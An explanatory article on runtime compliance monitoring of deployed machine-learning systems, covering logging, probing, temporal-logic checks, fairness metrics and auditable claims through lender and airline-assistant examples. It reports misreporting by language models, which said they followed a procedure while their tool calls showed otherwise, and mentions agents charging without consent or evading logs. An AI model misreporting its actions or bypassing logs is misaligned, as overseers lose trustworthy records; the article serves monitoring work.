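# Runtime compliance monitoring of deployed machine-learning systems: passive logging and active probing

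## What it means to monitor a deployed system for compliance

Runtime compliance monitoring means checking whether a machine-learning system already in use obeys the rules that apply to it. A lender that scores loan applications with a trained model has to follow lending law on every application for as long as it uses the model. An airline whose chatbot can charge a credit card needs to know that the chatbot never does so without the customer's agreement. The two basic ways to check are to read records of what the system did and to send it chosen inputs and examine its outputs.

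Compliance monitoring usually covers more than the model, which is a function whose parameters a computer has learned from data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, uses *system* to mean everything involved in putting a model to work: the data pipelines that feed it, the software that serves it, the application that uses its output, and the people who run all of this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, counts a system as *deployed* once it is in at least partial working operation, so a pilot with one customer in twenty qualifies.

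A *policy* is a stated rule that the system must obey, whether it comes from law, a contract or the organisation itself. A *violation* is an action, an output or a pattern of outputs that breaks a policy. The *monitor* consists of the people and software that check the running system against its policies.

### A lender and a booking assistant

A hypothetical online lender uses a model to score each applicant from a form and a credit file, and software approves or refuses the loan based on the score. One of the lender's policies requires every racial or ethnic group's approval rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This threshold comes from US employment guidelines, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites it as a notion of fairness that regulators have specified. The other policy requires the lender to give every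 applicant it refuses the specific reasons that produced the decision.

Another invented example is an airline's booking assistant, a language model that talks to customers in a chat window and can call tools, which are pieces of software that search for flights, hold a seat or charge a card. The assistant must get the customer's explicit confirmation of the itinerary and price before it calls the payment tool. It must never disclose internal fare codes, the labels the airline uses for its price classes and negotiated discounts.

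The evidence needed to detect a violation depends on the rule. A single chat message is enough to reveal a leaked fare code, but checking the payment rule requires the whole conversation, in order. Detecting unequal approval rates requires data from many applications, and recognizing a wrong reason for a refusal requires knowing how the score was produced.

A close real-life counterpart to the lender is Earnest, a student-loan company that settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million in July 2025. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* that one input to Earnest's refinancing model, the average loan-default rate at the applicant's college, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. At the time, the model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people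 had picked by hand. The office also alleged that Earnest gave inaccurate reasons for refusals, partly because of a step outside the model, in which employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors behind the score and so picked other reasons. Earnest denies the allegations.

### Passive logging and active probing

*Passive logging* means recording what the system does with real inputs and checking the records, without influencing the inputs. Earnest must now keep such records for each application, including the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used the prediction, the decision, the price offered and, if the borrower took the loan, the repayment history. For the booking assistant, the natural unit is a *trace*, the ordered record of one conversation with its messages, tool calls and resulting changes. A *checker*, which may be a short program or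 a human reader, searches the trace for a payment call with no confirmation before it.

In *active probing*, the monitor chooses inputs, sends them to the running system, and checks what the system does with them. Each test is called a *probe* and can be a single input or a scripted conversation. The lender's monitor could submit pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's college. The airline's monitor could play a customer who writes "that sounds nice" about a fare but never agrees to buy it, then check whether a charge appears.

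The methods a monitor can use depend a good deal on who the monitor is. Vadlamani and colleagues list the access that different auditors typically have. Internal teams can see everything, and regulators may review documentation or logs, but outside researchers and civil-society groups can usually only send inputs and read outputs. Logging is therefore mostly available to insiders and those with the power to demand records. Anyone who can use the system can probe it, including the *provider*, the organisation that supplies or operates it.

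### Why a system that passed at release can fail later

Both methods cost money, and it is fair to ask why a thorough test before release should not settle the matter.

One reason is that the inputs change. The lender's model may meet the four-fifths threshold on last year's applicants but miss it after a marketing campaign brings in people from different colleges. Vadlamani and colleagues add that users adjust their behaviour in response to a system's outputs and find uses for it that nobody anticipated.

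The model changes as well. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), a paper on policy software developed with IBM's governance staff, observes that new models appear quickly and that developers build agents on several models at once, sometimes opaquely. It proposes specifying the compliance requirements once and verifying them at runtime for every model.

Changes to other parts of the system can do just as much damage as changes to the model. Suppose the airline upgrades its flight-search tool, and the new version returns the fare code with each result. The assistant now writes its replies from text that contains those codes. Or suppose someone edits the assistant's standing instructions to make it close sales faster. The edit may remove the confirmation rule.

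The rule a system must follow can change even when the system does not. US lenders had long faced liability under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for practices that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, removed this "effects test", according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the change, reports that it took effect on July 21. An unchanged model was therefore subject to a different federal rule on July 21 than on July 20. The earlier rule could return, as Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a new lawsuit against the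 change on October 29, with NCLC among the plaintiffs' lawyers. Even without the federal rule, the lender's approval-rate policy can still apply, since state law or the lender's own rulebook may impose it. Massachusetts, for example, brought its allegations against Earnest under the state's consumer-protection act.

A language model can also give different outputs to the same input. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, point out that one deployment can therefore comply in one dialogue and break a rule in another, with no change in code, instructions or model weights. A release test can miss such violations when they are rare. In a hypothetical example, the booking assistant discloses a fare code in one conversation out of 2,000. A test of 500 similar conversations would have about a 78% chance of showing no disclosure (0.9995 to the power of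 500). At 3,000 conversations a day, the live assistant would disclose a code once or twice a day on average.

Under its settlement, Earnest must test its underwriting models for fair lending every year and after "trigger events". The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office lists as examples an updated or new model, credible complaints from employees, and changes in regulatory guidance or industry norms. The examples don't include a shift in who applies for loans. Nobody announces such a shift, so it may go undetected until the next yearly test, which could be up to a year later.

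### An accurate, stable model that breaks a rule

Compliance monitoring is easy to confuse with the other checks that organisations already run on their systems. An example shows how they differ. Over three months, the lender receives 6,000 applications from group A and 4,000 from group B. It approves 3,600 (60%) from group A and 1,680 (42%) from group B. The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.70, below the required 0.80. Yet the model still predicts defaults as well as it did at launch, and the mix of applicants has not changed.

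In the pre-deployment evaluation, the lender's engineers measured how well the model's score predicted default. The model did well, but nobody compared approval rates. A broader evaluation would have caught the problem, but the model is now in use, and the old test report contains no sign of a violation.

Performance monitoring tracks accuracy over time, and drift monitoring looks for changes in the data relative to a baseline. Neither detects the lender's violation, because it has been present since the first day and nothing has changed. Naveed and colleagues also warn that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its fairness deteriorates. A drift alarm may also go off when the system complies with every policy, for example after an influx of wealthier applicants.

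A filter inspects an output and stops it if it looks wrong. In this case, no individual refusal looks wrong, so the filter doesn't stop any of them.

Incident reporting collects accounts from people who have noticed a harm, but a refused applicant sees only one letter and cannot know any group's approval rate. Rao and colleagues quote a concern from the literature that harms affecting thousands of people may be unobservable in any individual case. Participants in their workshops also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers.

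The compliance monitor computes the two approval rates from the decision records and compares their ratio with the policy. The arithmetic is simple, but the choice to compare approval rates can be bitterly contested, and without a stated policy the same data can support opposite verdicts. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and found racial disparities in its false positives, the people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how an auditing tool called AVOIR confirmed both claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

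### Monitoring and blocking

Filters often block and monitor at the same time. Blocking changes what happens, while monitoring lets people know what happened or what the system tried to do.

Kahani and colleagues built C-Trace, a program that does both. It sits between a customer-service agent and the agent's tools and checks four rules drawn from European data-protection law. When the agent tries to send a marketing email, C-Trace looks back through the conversation for a recorded consent. Depending on its checks, it forwards a call, strips out data the call does not need, or blocks the call. A filter that reads messages one at a time could not catch a missing consent, because the email, like the airline's payment call, looks harmless by itself.

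C-Trace keeps two traces. The accepted trace contains only what was allowed through, and the agent continues from it. The audit trace contains everything C-Trace observed, including blocked calls, with the verdict on each, and a compliance reviewer reads it. This review is needed even when the blocking is perfect. If the booking assistant attempts forty unconfirmed payments a day and software stops every one, no customer loses money, but a single software fault could result in the airline making forty wrongful charges.

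Blocking is also imperfect. Kahani and colleagues ran scripted dialogues designed to induce violations, after deliberately adding 10% errors to the component that labels the data in each message. Up to 12% of the attempts succeeded, and the false-positive rate reached 16%. A false alarm also does more harm in a blocker, where it stops a legitimate booking, than in a monitor, where it takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A monitor can therefore be set to flag weaker evidence. Blocking hardly makes sense for the lender's approval rates, because the violation is not in any single decision that software could hold back.

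### The NIST categories

Rao and colleagues set out to survey the whole field of monitoring deployed systems. Their report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They put attendance at over 250, although their figures for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

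| Category | What the monitor asks | In the running examples |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does the credit score still predict default? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do the booking tools respond in time? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers understand what the assistant offers them? |
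| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can a stranger talk the assistant into a free ticket? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to the relevant rules? | Did a confirmation precede every payment? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Does automated lending widen access to credit? |

Rao and colleagues define compliance monitoring as measuring system components for "adherence to relevant laws, regulations, standards, controls, and guidelines". One of their illustrative remarks concerns a company's internal acceptable-use policy, so the category includes rules that an organisation sets for itself, such as the ban on disclosing fare codes. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. If a customer tricks the assistant into revealing a fare code, the event belongs under both security and compliance.

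Compliance made up a comparatively small share of both the workshop remarks and the literature. Discussion of it focused more on what to monitor than on how, while discussion of functionality focused more on how. Participants said many organisations do not look for violations of their own terms of service, and that the rules are complex and keep changing. Rao and colleagues add, from the literature, that policies also differ from place to place. One participant asked how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring, given how many compliance failures there are.

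This evidence comes from notes of unrecorded meetings and from papers released by June 2025, and it shows what people discussed. Because so few remarks concerned compliance, the lack of discussion about methods may partly reflect who attended. However, Naveed and colleagues found a shortage of tested methods across machine-learning monitoring as a whole. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 do not formally evaluate it, and only nine report an evaluation in live production.

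## Turning a written policy into a checkable rule

An airline's rulebook might contain "never charge a customer without consent", and a lender's might contain "treat all applicants fairly". No program can test either rule as written, and two careful people could disagree about whether the same records comply with it. Before monitoring can start, someone has to restate the policy as a *predicate*, a condition that is either true or false of a given set of records. The form of the predicate depends mostly on what a checker has to examine: one event, a sequence of events, many cases together, a case that never happened, or the meaning of a text.

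### Rules about a single event

The ban on disclosing fare codes is the easy case. If F is the list of internal codes, the predicate is:

for every message m that the assistant sends, m contains no code in F

A small change of wording can make a rule harder to check. "No transaction above $10,000" can be checked one transaction at a time. A ban on exceeding an account's daily limit, an example from *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), requires a running total, because a $20 payment can cross the limit. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. The program adds up each user's transactions and raises an alarm when any user's total passes 500.

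### Rules about the order of events

For rules about order, such as the airline's payment rule, Alamdari and colleagues use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a notation that engineers already use to specify hardware and software. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each step of a trace. For the booking assistant, *pay* is true at a step where the assistant calls the payment tool, and *confirm* is true at a step where the customer accepts the itinerary and price. The usual connectives join propositions (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then"), and LTL adds operators for time:

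- ○p: p is true at the next step.
- p U q ("p until q"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- ◇p ("eventually p"): p is true now or at some later step.
- □p ("always p"): p is true now and at every later step.

One of their customer-service examples, a ban on shipping a product until after payment is confirmed, has the same shape as the airline's rule. A first attempt at "no payment before confirmation" would be:

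¬pay U confirm

This is slightly wrong. A customer who asks about fares and leaves never confirms anything, so the conversation fails the formula although the assistant did nothing improper. The repair is to allow for conversations with no payment at all:

(¬pay U confirm) ∨ □¬pay

Logicians call this combination "weak until" and shorten it to ¬pay W confirm. It still has a loophole, because it constrains only the steps before the first confirmation. The assistant could get a "yes" to a $90 fare, charge for it, and then charge $400 for an upgrade that nobody agreed to. The airline can close the gap with two more formulas, in which *change* is true when the itinerary or price changes:

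□(pay → ○(¬pay W confirm))

□(change → (¬pay W confirm))

After each payment or change to the booking, the assistant needs a new confirmation before it may charge again, details that the one-line English rule did not specify.

LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, but a monitor observes only a finite number of steps. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use three values. A formula is satisfied if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, violated if every continuation violates it, and otherwise "not violated or satisfied yet". For example, the formula ¬pay W confirm, which forbids payment before confirmation, is violated as soon as a charge occurs without a prior confirmation. Some rules can never be shown to be violated, such as a rule that a company must "eventually" pay each valid invoice. The payment could always come after the log ends, so the rule needs a deadline to be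 checkable.

### Statistical rules

For the lender's approval-rate policy, write A = 1 for an approval, G for the applicant's group, and P(A = 1 | G = g) for the share of group g's applications that the lender approves. The four-fifths threshold is then:

lowest P(A = 1 | G = g) ÷ highest P(A = 1 | G = g) ≥ 0.80

The lender's ratio of 0.70 breaks the policy. Researchers often prefer a difference to a ratio. *Demographic parity*, as Baumeister and colleagues define it for two groups, requires the rates to differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ε:

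|P(A = 1 | G = 1) − P(A = 1 | G = 0)| ≤ ε

These formulas can lead to different compliance verdicts. If a lender approves 5% of one group and 3% of the other, the difference in approval rates is only 0.02, which most tolerances would allow, but the ratio is 0.60.

Another variant, *conditional statistical parity*, compares only applicants who share some legitimate factor L, such as the type of loan:

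|P(A = 1 | L = 1, G = 1) − P(A = 1 | L = 1, G = 0)| ≤ ε

Suppose the lender approves 70% of applications for small loans and 30% for large ones, regardless of group. Group A sent 4,500 of its 6,000 applications for small loans, and group B only 1,200 of its 4,000. These figures produce the lender's actual overall approval rates of 60% for group A and 42% for group B. The lender fails the four-fifths test, because group B's rate is only 70% of group A's, but it satisfies conditional parity exactly. No formula can settle whether loan size is a legitimate factor, because that depends on law and purpose. Baumeister and colleagues note that whoever writes the specification has to decide this in advance.

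*Equalized odds* applies to predictions. With Ŷ for the prediction and Y for what actually happened, it requires both of these:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = 0)| ≤ ε

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = 1)| ≤ ε

The first line compares false positive rates and the second compares true positive rates. A checker needs the real outcomes, but a lender learns only whether its borrowers repaid, not whether the people it refused would have.

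### COMPAS: opposite verdicts from the same data

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was about which of several formulas like these to use. ProPublica compared the tool's error rates for black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.8% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. Both gaps exceed a tolerance of 0.05, so the tool fails both conditions of equalized odds.

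The developer, Northpointe, reanalysed ProPublica's data, and Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Its criterion was *predictive parity*, a close relative of calibration, which requires a high-risk rating to prove right equally often in each group:

|P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = 0)| ≤ ε

In ProPublica's counts, 63% of black defendants with a medium or high rating reoffended (1,369 of 2,174), compared with 59% of white defendants with those ratings (505 of 854). COMPAS passes with the same tolerance of 0.05 because the difference is about 4 percentage points.

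The two criteria conflict because the quantities behind them are linked. For any group:

false positive rate = (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (wrong high ratings ÷ right high ratings) × true positive rate

In this data, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so the first factor is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If high ratings were right equally often in both groups, and the tool caught the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rates would have to be in the ratio 1.06 to 0.65. No tool can meet both definitions exactly while the groups reoffend at different rates, except in trivial cases such as a tool that never errs.

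The choice of definition also determines which flaws in the data matter. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists' dataset contained too many reoffenders. They made up 45.1% of the dataset, but would have made up 36.2% with a consistent cut-off date. This error changes the share of high ratings that prove right but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it affects a check of Northpointe's criterion much more than a check of ProPublica's.

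I would not call either definition the correct one.

### Counterfactual rules

Some policies concern a case that never occurred. The lender might promise to make the same decision about an applicant if only the applicant's race were different. If f is the decision procedure, x the rest of the application, and a and b two groups, the simplest version is:

f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every application x

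A monitor cannot check this from the lender's decision records alone, because each applicant appears with only one group. It has to create a copy of the application with only the group changed and submit it to the model.

The equation also holds trivially if the model never receives the applicant's race, even when another input, such as the default rate at the applicant's college, carries much of the same information. A stricter rule, *counterfactual fairness*, compares the real application with the one the same person would have submitted as a member of the other group, perhaps from a different college and with a different credit history. Baumeister and colleagues write that their techniques can encode this property too. But nobody can observe the second application, so the verdict would depend on a causal model of how group membership affects which college a person attends and their credit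 history, and people can reasonably disagree about that model.

### Rules that need interpretation

"Discloses no identifying information" is much harder to check than the ban on fare codes, though the two rules look similar. A program can search for passport numbers and email addresses, but it will miss a reply that mentions "the violinist who flies to Oslo every Friday with a cello in the next seat", which may identify her to anyone who knows her. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses this rule as its example of a policy that the fields of a log cannot decide, however complete the log is.

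The predicate in such cases has to contain a judgment:

J(t, g) = "complies" for every trace t

Here g is a written guideline with definitions and borderline examples, and J is a reader who applies it. J may be a person or a language model, called a *model judge*, and either will make mistakes.

Rules that look mechanical can also require judgments of this kind. The payment formula treats *confirm* as true or false, but someone or something has to decide whether "that sounds nice" counts. Alamdari and colleagues assign this decision to a *labelling function*, which takes the conversation so far and returns the propositions that are true at the current step. It can be a string search, a trained classifier, a human or a language model. Their proof that the monitor's verdicts are correct assumes that the labelling function never errs. The airline could avoid most of the difficulty by making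 customers press a "Confirm and pay" button, because software can log a button press as a single event.

### From a vague statement to an auditable claim

A verdict requires more than a predicate. An airline that says "our assistant never charges a customer without consent" has not said when, under which version of its rules, or according to whose records. Zhao and colleagues adapt a test that assurance practitioners apply before accepting an engagement. They call a claim about an AI agent *auditable* if it specifies four things before anyone reads the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and the named writer of each, and the decision rule. The records must also be obtainable. The claim "our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four.

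The airline's statement could become the following claim, with invented details.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Payment policy, version 2: before each charge, the customer must press "Confirm and pay" on a screen showing the current itinerary and total price. Any change to either cancels the confirmation. |
| Actions and period | Every card charge that the assistant started between 1 and 30 November 2026 |
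| Records and writers | Conversation and tool-call log (the assistant's software); button log (the airline's web server); list of charges (the card processor) |
| Decision rule | Match each charge on the processor's list to an earlier, uncancelled button press for the same itinerary and amount. One charge with no match in a complete button log contradicts the claim. A match for every charge, on a complete list, supports it. Anything else leaves it undecidable. |

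Who writes each record matters because the assistant's own software might fail to record the charge that broke the rule. The card processor's list is an *independent record*, meaning a record whose writer is outside the monitored system's control.

The version matters because policies and the guidelines behind them can change. The US guidelines that contain the four-fifths threshold may soon be rescinded. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found their framework inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law on discrimination at work. The National Law Review reports that the regulator's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. A lender that has written the threshold into its own rulebook can still check its decisions against it, if the compliance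 claim cites the rulebook and its version.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original sentence. It leaves out charges by the airline's telephone staff and does not cover December. More seriously, it replaces consent with a button press. A charge would pass the check even if the customer pressed the button after the assistant wrongly described the fare as refundable, without reading the screen, or with someone else's card. When Zhao and colleagues rewrite a firm's statement that a person approves every external email, they likewise list what the approver understood as something that cannot be checked, even with complete records.

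### Contradicted, supported, undecidable

Suppose the card processor lists 12,400 charges for November. The claim is *contradicted* if even one charge provably has no matching button press. It is *supported* only if the list is complete and every charge matches a press. If 12,399 match and the airline has lost the web server's log for the hour of the remaining charge, the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing log.

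The asymmetry follows from the word "every". One counterexample disproves a universal claim, but no number of good cases can prove it while others remain unexamined. Zhao and colleagues give a short proof using two hypothetical versions of November with identical records. In the first, the assistant made only the charges in its log, all of them proper. In the second, it also made an improper charge and did not record it. An auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so "undecidable" is the only safe answer.

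Showing that a system broke a rule can also require complete records. One authentic message containing a leaked fare code is enough to show a violation. But showing that a charge was unconfirmed requires a button log that is complete for the period in which the customer could have confirmed, because a gap in the log looks the same as a missing confirmation.

"Undecidable" also differs from the "not violated or satisfied yet" of temporal logic. Waiting may resolve the latter. A lost log stays lost.

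A single refusal cannot contradict a claim about approval rates, but the three verdicts still apply if the decision rule covers missing data. Suppose the lender has lost the outcomes of 200 of group B's 4,000 applications, and the other 3,800 include 1,680 approvals. Even if all 200 were approvals, group B's approval rate would be 47% and the ratio 0.78, so the claim is contradicted. If 300 outcomes were lost and the known approvals were still 1,680, the ratio could be as high as 0.83, and the claim would be undecidable.

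Some sources do not treat a missing record as neutral. Zhao and colleagues treat a lost log as a finding in its own right, but hold that it would be an error to report a violation because of it. The US hiring guidelines published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) are harsher, and let federal agencies infer that a selection process had an adverse impact if the employer has not kept the required data and a group is underrepresented in its workforce. Otherwise an employer could gain by keeping poor records.

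### The objection that the formula is only a proxy

Turning a policy into a checkable rule can replace the rule people care about with one that is easy to compute. The four-fifths threshold is an example. According to the EEOC, agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but the guidelines list exceptions. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers or if a special recruiting programme has made the pool of applicants unusual. A monitor that only computes the ratio therefore applies a cruder test than the guidelines do. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) acknowledges that the rule's arithmetic is straightforward but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use.

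A lender can also meet the formula while defeating its purpose. It could discourage group B's weaker applicants before they apply. Its approval rate for group B would rise and the ratio would improve, but fewer people from group B would get loans. The guidelines make an exception for employers who disproportionately discourage applicants, but the formula has no term for this. Alamdari and colleagues advocate formal rules but acknowledge the general danger, which they call the "Formalism Trap". They note that a formal representation can miss much of a social concept, and that the choice of what to encode reflects whose interests the rule's writers put first.

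Nobody can audit a criterion that nobody has stated. Alamdari and colleagues cite a call for explicit, verifiable criteria in place of vague assessments of whether a system is "fair" or "safe". Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much work on AI safety relies on the view that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it", which gives an outside auditor nothing to test. Reviewers still use proxies when the criterion is vague, but each applies a private one, and the provider can choose among them after seeing the results. ProPublica and Northpointe at least ended up with formulas that others could recompute.

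I find the reply convincing as a case for writing criteria down, but it does not show that any particular formula captures the policy. People who know the law and the rule's purpose have to argue that separately. There is also little evidence yet on how well the method of Zhao and colleagues works in practice, since they illustrated it with invented records and did not test it. Their worksheet does keep the original statement beside the rewritten claim, with a line for what still cannot be checked, so a reader can see the gap and dispute it. The lender could also borrow the structure of the hiring guidelines and open an investigation whenever the ratio falls below 0.80. If group B's applications had suddenly halved, a ratio above 0.80 would not be enough to end an investigation.

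## Finding violations in recorded activity

In passive monitoring, software captures events as they happen and links related events into a trace. Checkers compare each trace with the policies, people review what the checkers flag, and someone records the outcome. A violation can be missed at any of these steps, and another step is often less reliable than the checker.

### Capturing and linking events

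*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, uses *instrumentation* to mean whatever observes the running system for the monitor. A monitor cannot find a violation that the instrumentation did not capture.

When the booking assistant charges a card, the language model writes a request and the program around the model, called the *harness*, carries it out. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) put their recorder at the point in the harness that every tool call passes through. One piece of code can then record the name, arguments and reported result of each call, and nobody has to modify the tools.

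The lender has more places to monitor. The model scores an application form and a credit file, other software applies a cut-off, and the lender sends a letter. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues advise developers to list all such *data paths* and decide which requirements could fail on each one. A log of only the model's inputs and scores would not have recorded Earnest's drop-down menu.

Logs need shared identifiers so that the monitor can link their events. The airline's assistant, its web server and the card processor each keep a separate log, timed by a separate clock. If the entries don't share a conversation number, the monitor has to match them by time and amount, and it cannot tell apart two customers who each pay $90 in the same minute.

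| Field | What the monitor cannot decide without it |
|---|---|
| Time and position in the sequence | Whether the customer confirmed before the charge or after it |
| Conversation or application number | Which confirmation belongs to which charge |
| Who acted | Whether the assistant or the customer cancelled the booking |
| Model and prompt version | Which other conversations the same fault may have affected, or whether the lender's model would return the same score again |
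| Input | Whether the customer asked for the change, or whether the applicant's file supports the stated reason for refusal |
| Output | Whether a reply disclosed a fare code |
| Tool call with arguments and result | Whether the assistant charged the card, and how much |
| Authorisation | Whether anyone approved this particular charge |
| Policy version | Whether the action broke the rule in force that day |

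An authorisation has to identify the exact action it covers, so a log entry that contained only "approved: yes" would not be enough. Hua and colleagues copy each permission decision directly from the harness, and their verifier accepts it only if it came before the call and matches the call's session, tool and arguments. For example, permission to send an email to Alice does not cover a changed message or a different recipient.

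### Why a transcript may not show what the assistant did

A conversation transcript is easy to store and read, but it can mislead when a rule concerns actions. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether language models follow an instructed procedure, such as opening each of 50 files individually. With the plainest wording of the request, the six models followed the procedure in none of their 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 nevertheless agreed to it in all ten of its sessions.

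These are old models, and a single correction fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions. The detection results are more useful for monitoring. Nine people read the text output of 29 pairs of sessions without seeing the tool calls. A majority of the readers correctly identified none of the 15 sessions that had complied. Language models given the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. A program that read the tool-call log was right at least 95% of the time, but on an easier version of the question with only two possible answers.

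Shin also offers a proof that no human or machine can detect the gap from the text alone, but the theorem it relies on, the data processing inequality, doesn't establish this. It implies only that no analysis can extract more information about the actions than the text contains. The text may contain a good deal, and the language models' scores suggest that it contained some here. But if the assistant writes "I have compared all five fares" whether it ran five searches or one, no analysis of that sentence can show how many it ran.

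In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) illustrate the same problem with two runs of a coding assistant that gave identical answers. In one run the assistant searched the files first, and in the other it answered from what the model had learned in training. They remedy this by checking mechanically that every name, file path and number in the answer appears in an earlier tool result. The airline could apply this check to quoted prices, which would catch an invented fare but not a genuine fare for the wrong date.

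Tool-call records show the result the tool reported, so a recorded "payment successful" may not match what the card processor did. The records are also useful only if the assistant cannot alter them or bypass the logging.

### Fixed predicates

The simplest checker is a short program that applies a fixed condition. For the lender, it could test whether every reason in a refusal letter is a factor that the scoring software recorded as lowering that applicant's score. The program produces the same result each time for the same record and needs very little computing power, and a reviewer can read exactly what it tests.

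Many operational rules can be written as fixed conditions on recorded activity. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a simulated flight-booking assistant with 20 policies, including confirmation before changes and a ban on disclosing internal fare codes. They wrote 16 of the policies as fixed conditions on the tool calls, the replies and the booking database. While they trained their automated tester, a model judge helped score the other four, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed.

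Hua and colleagues measured how well fixed predicates detect violations in three collections of agent tasks. The predicates covered destructive actions without permission, actions outside an allowed scope, payments to unapproved merchants or above a cap, data sent to outside recipients, and limits on counts or running totals. They detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. Many of the misses occurred because the evidence, such as a user's consent, existed only in conversational text. When the researchers changed the harness to record authorisations and security-relevant information as structured data, detection rose to 79.8% and false positives rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

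Better records raised the detection rate by 16 percentage points. A fifth of the violating runs still went undetected, even in tests that assumed faithful recording.

Some properties cannot be checked in time from any record. The lender will not know for years whether its scores were accurate for this month's applicants. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend using a surrogate in these cases, such as how far the incoming data lie from the training data. An alarm from a surrogate is a reason to investigate, but the lender would still need outcomes to establish a violation.

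### A temporal monitor, event by event

For rules about order, Alamdari and colleagues use *progression*, which rewrites a formula after every event so that it states what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Take the airline's formula ¬pay W confirm, which forbids payment before confirmation. There are three possible rewrites:

- If the customer confirms at this step, the formula becomes true and drops out.
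- If there is neither a confirmation nor a payment, the formula stays as it is.
- If there is a payment without a confirmation, the formula becomes false, which is a violation.

The airline's full policy also has two standing rules, which reinstate the formula after each payment and whenever the itinerary or price changes. In the trace below, L stands for ¬pay W confirm. The monitor starts with L in force.

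| Event | True proposition | Condition on what follows, besides the standing rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer confirms a $90 fare | confirm | none |
| 2. Assistant charges $90 | pay | L |
| 3. Customer confirms a $400 upgrade | confirm | none |
| 4. Price of the upgrade rises to $430 | change | L |
| 5. Assistant charges $430 | pay | false |

The verdict is "not violated or satisfied yet" through event 4 and "violated" at event 5. A cruder check that only requires each charge to have its own earlier confirmation would pass this trace, because confirmations and charges alternate.

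The monitor also keeps a *witness*, a list of the events that changed the formula, with the formula after each one. Here all five events are on the list. If the customer had also sent forty messages about baggage, the witness would still have five entries, and a reviewer could see at once why the monitor reported a violation. A variant of the program resets after each violation so that it can count later ones.

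Alamdari and colleagues compared this design with model judges in three simulated settings: truck deliveries, cooking and school science experiments. The language model only labels each step with the propositions that are true, and the monitor tracks their order. Small labelling models matched or beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that judged whole logs by themselves. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve them, which suggests that they had trouble tracking the sequence.

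A second experiment isolated that difficulty by using artificial logs of random events and varying the distance between two related events from 1 step to 1,000. On a simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a distance of about 10, while the frontier models of the time stayed accurate. The frontier models became less accurate on a more complicated rule, and also as the number of rules to check at once rose from 1 to 20.

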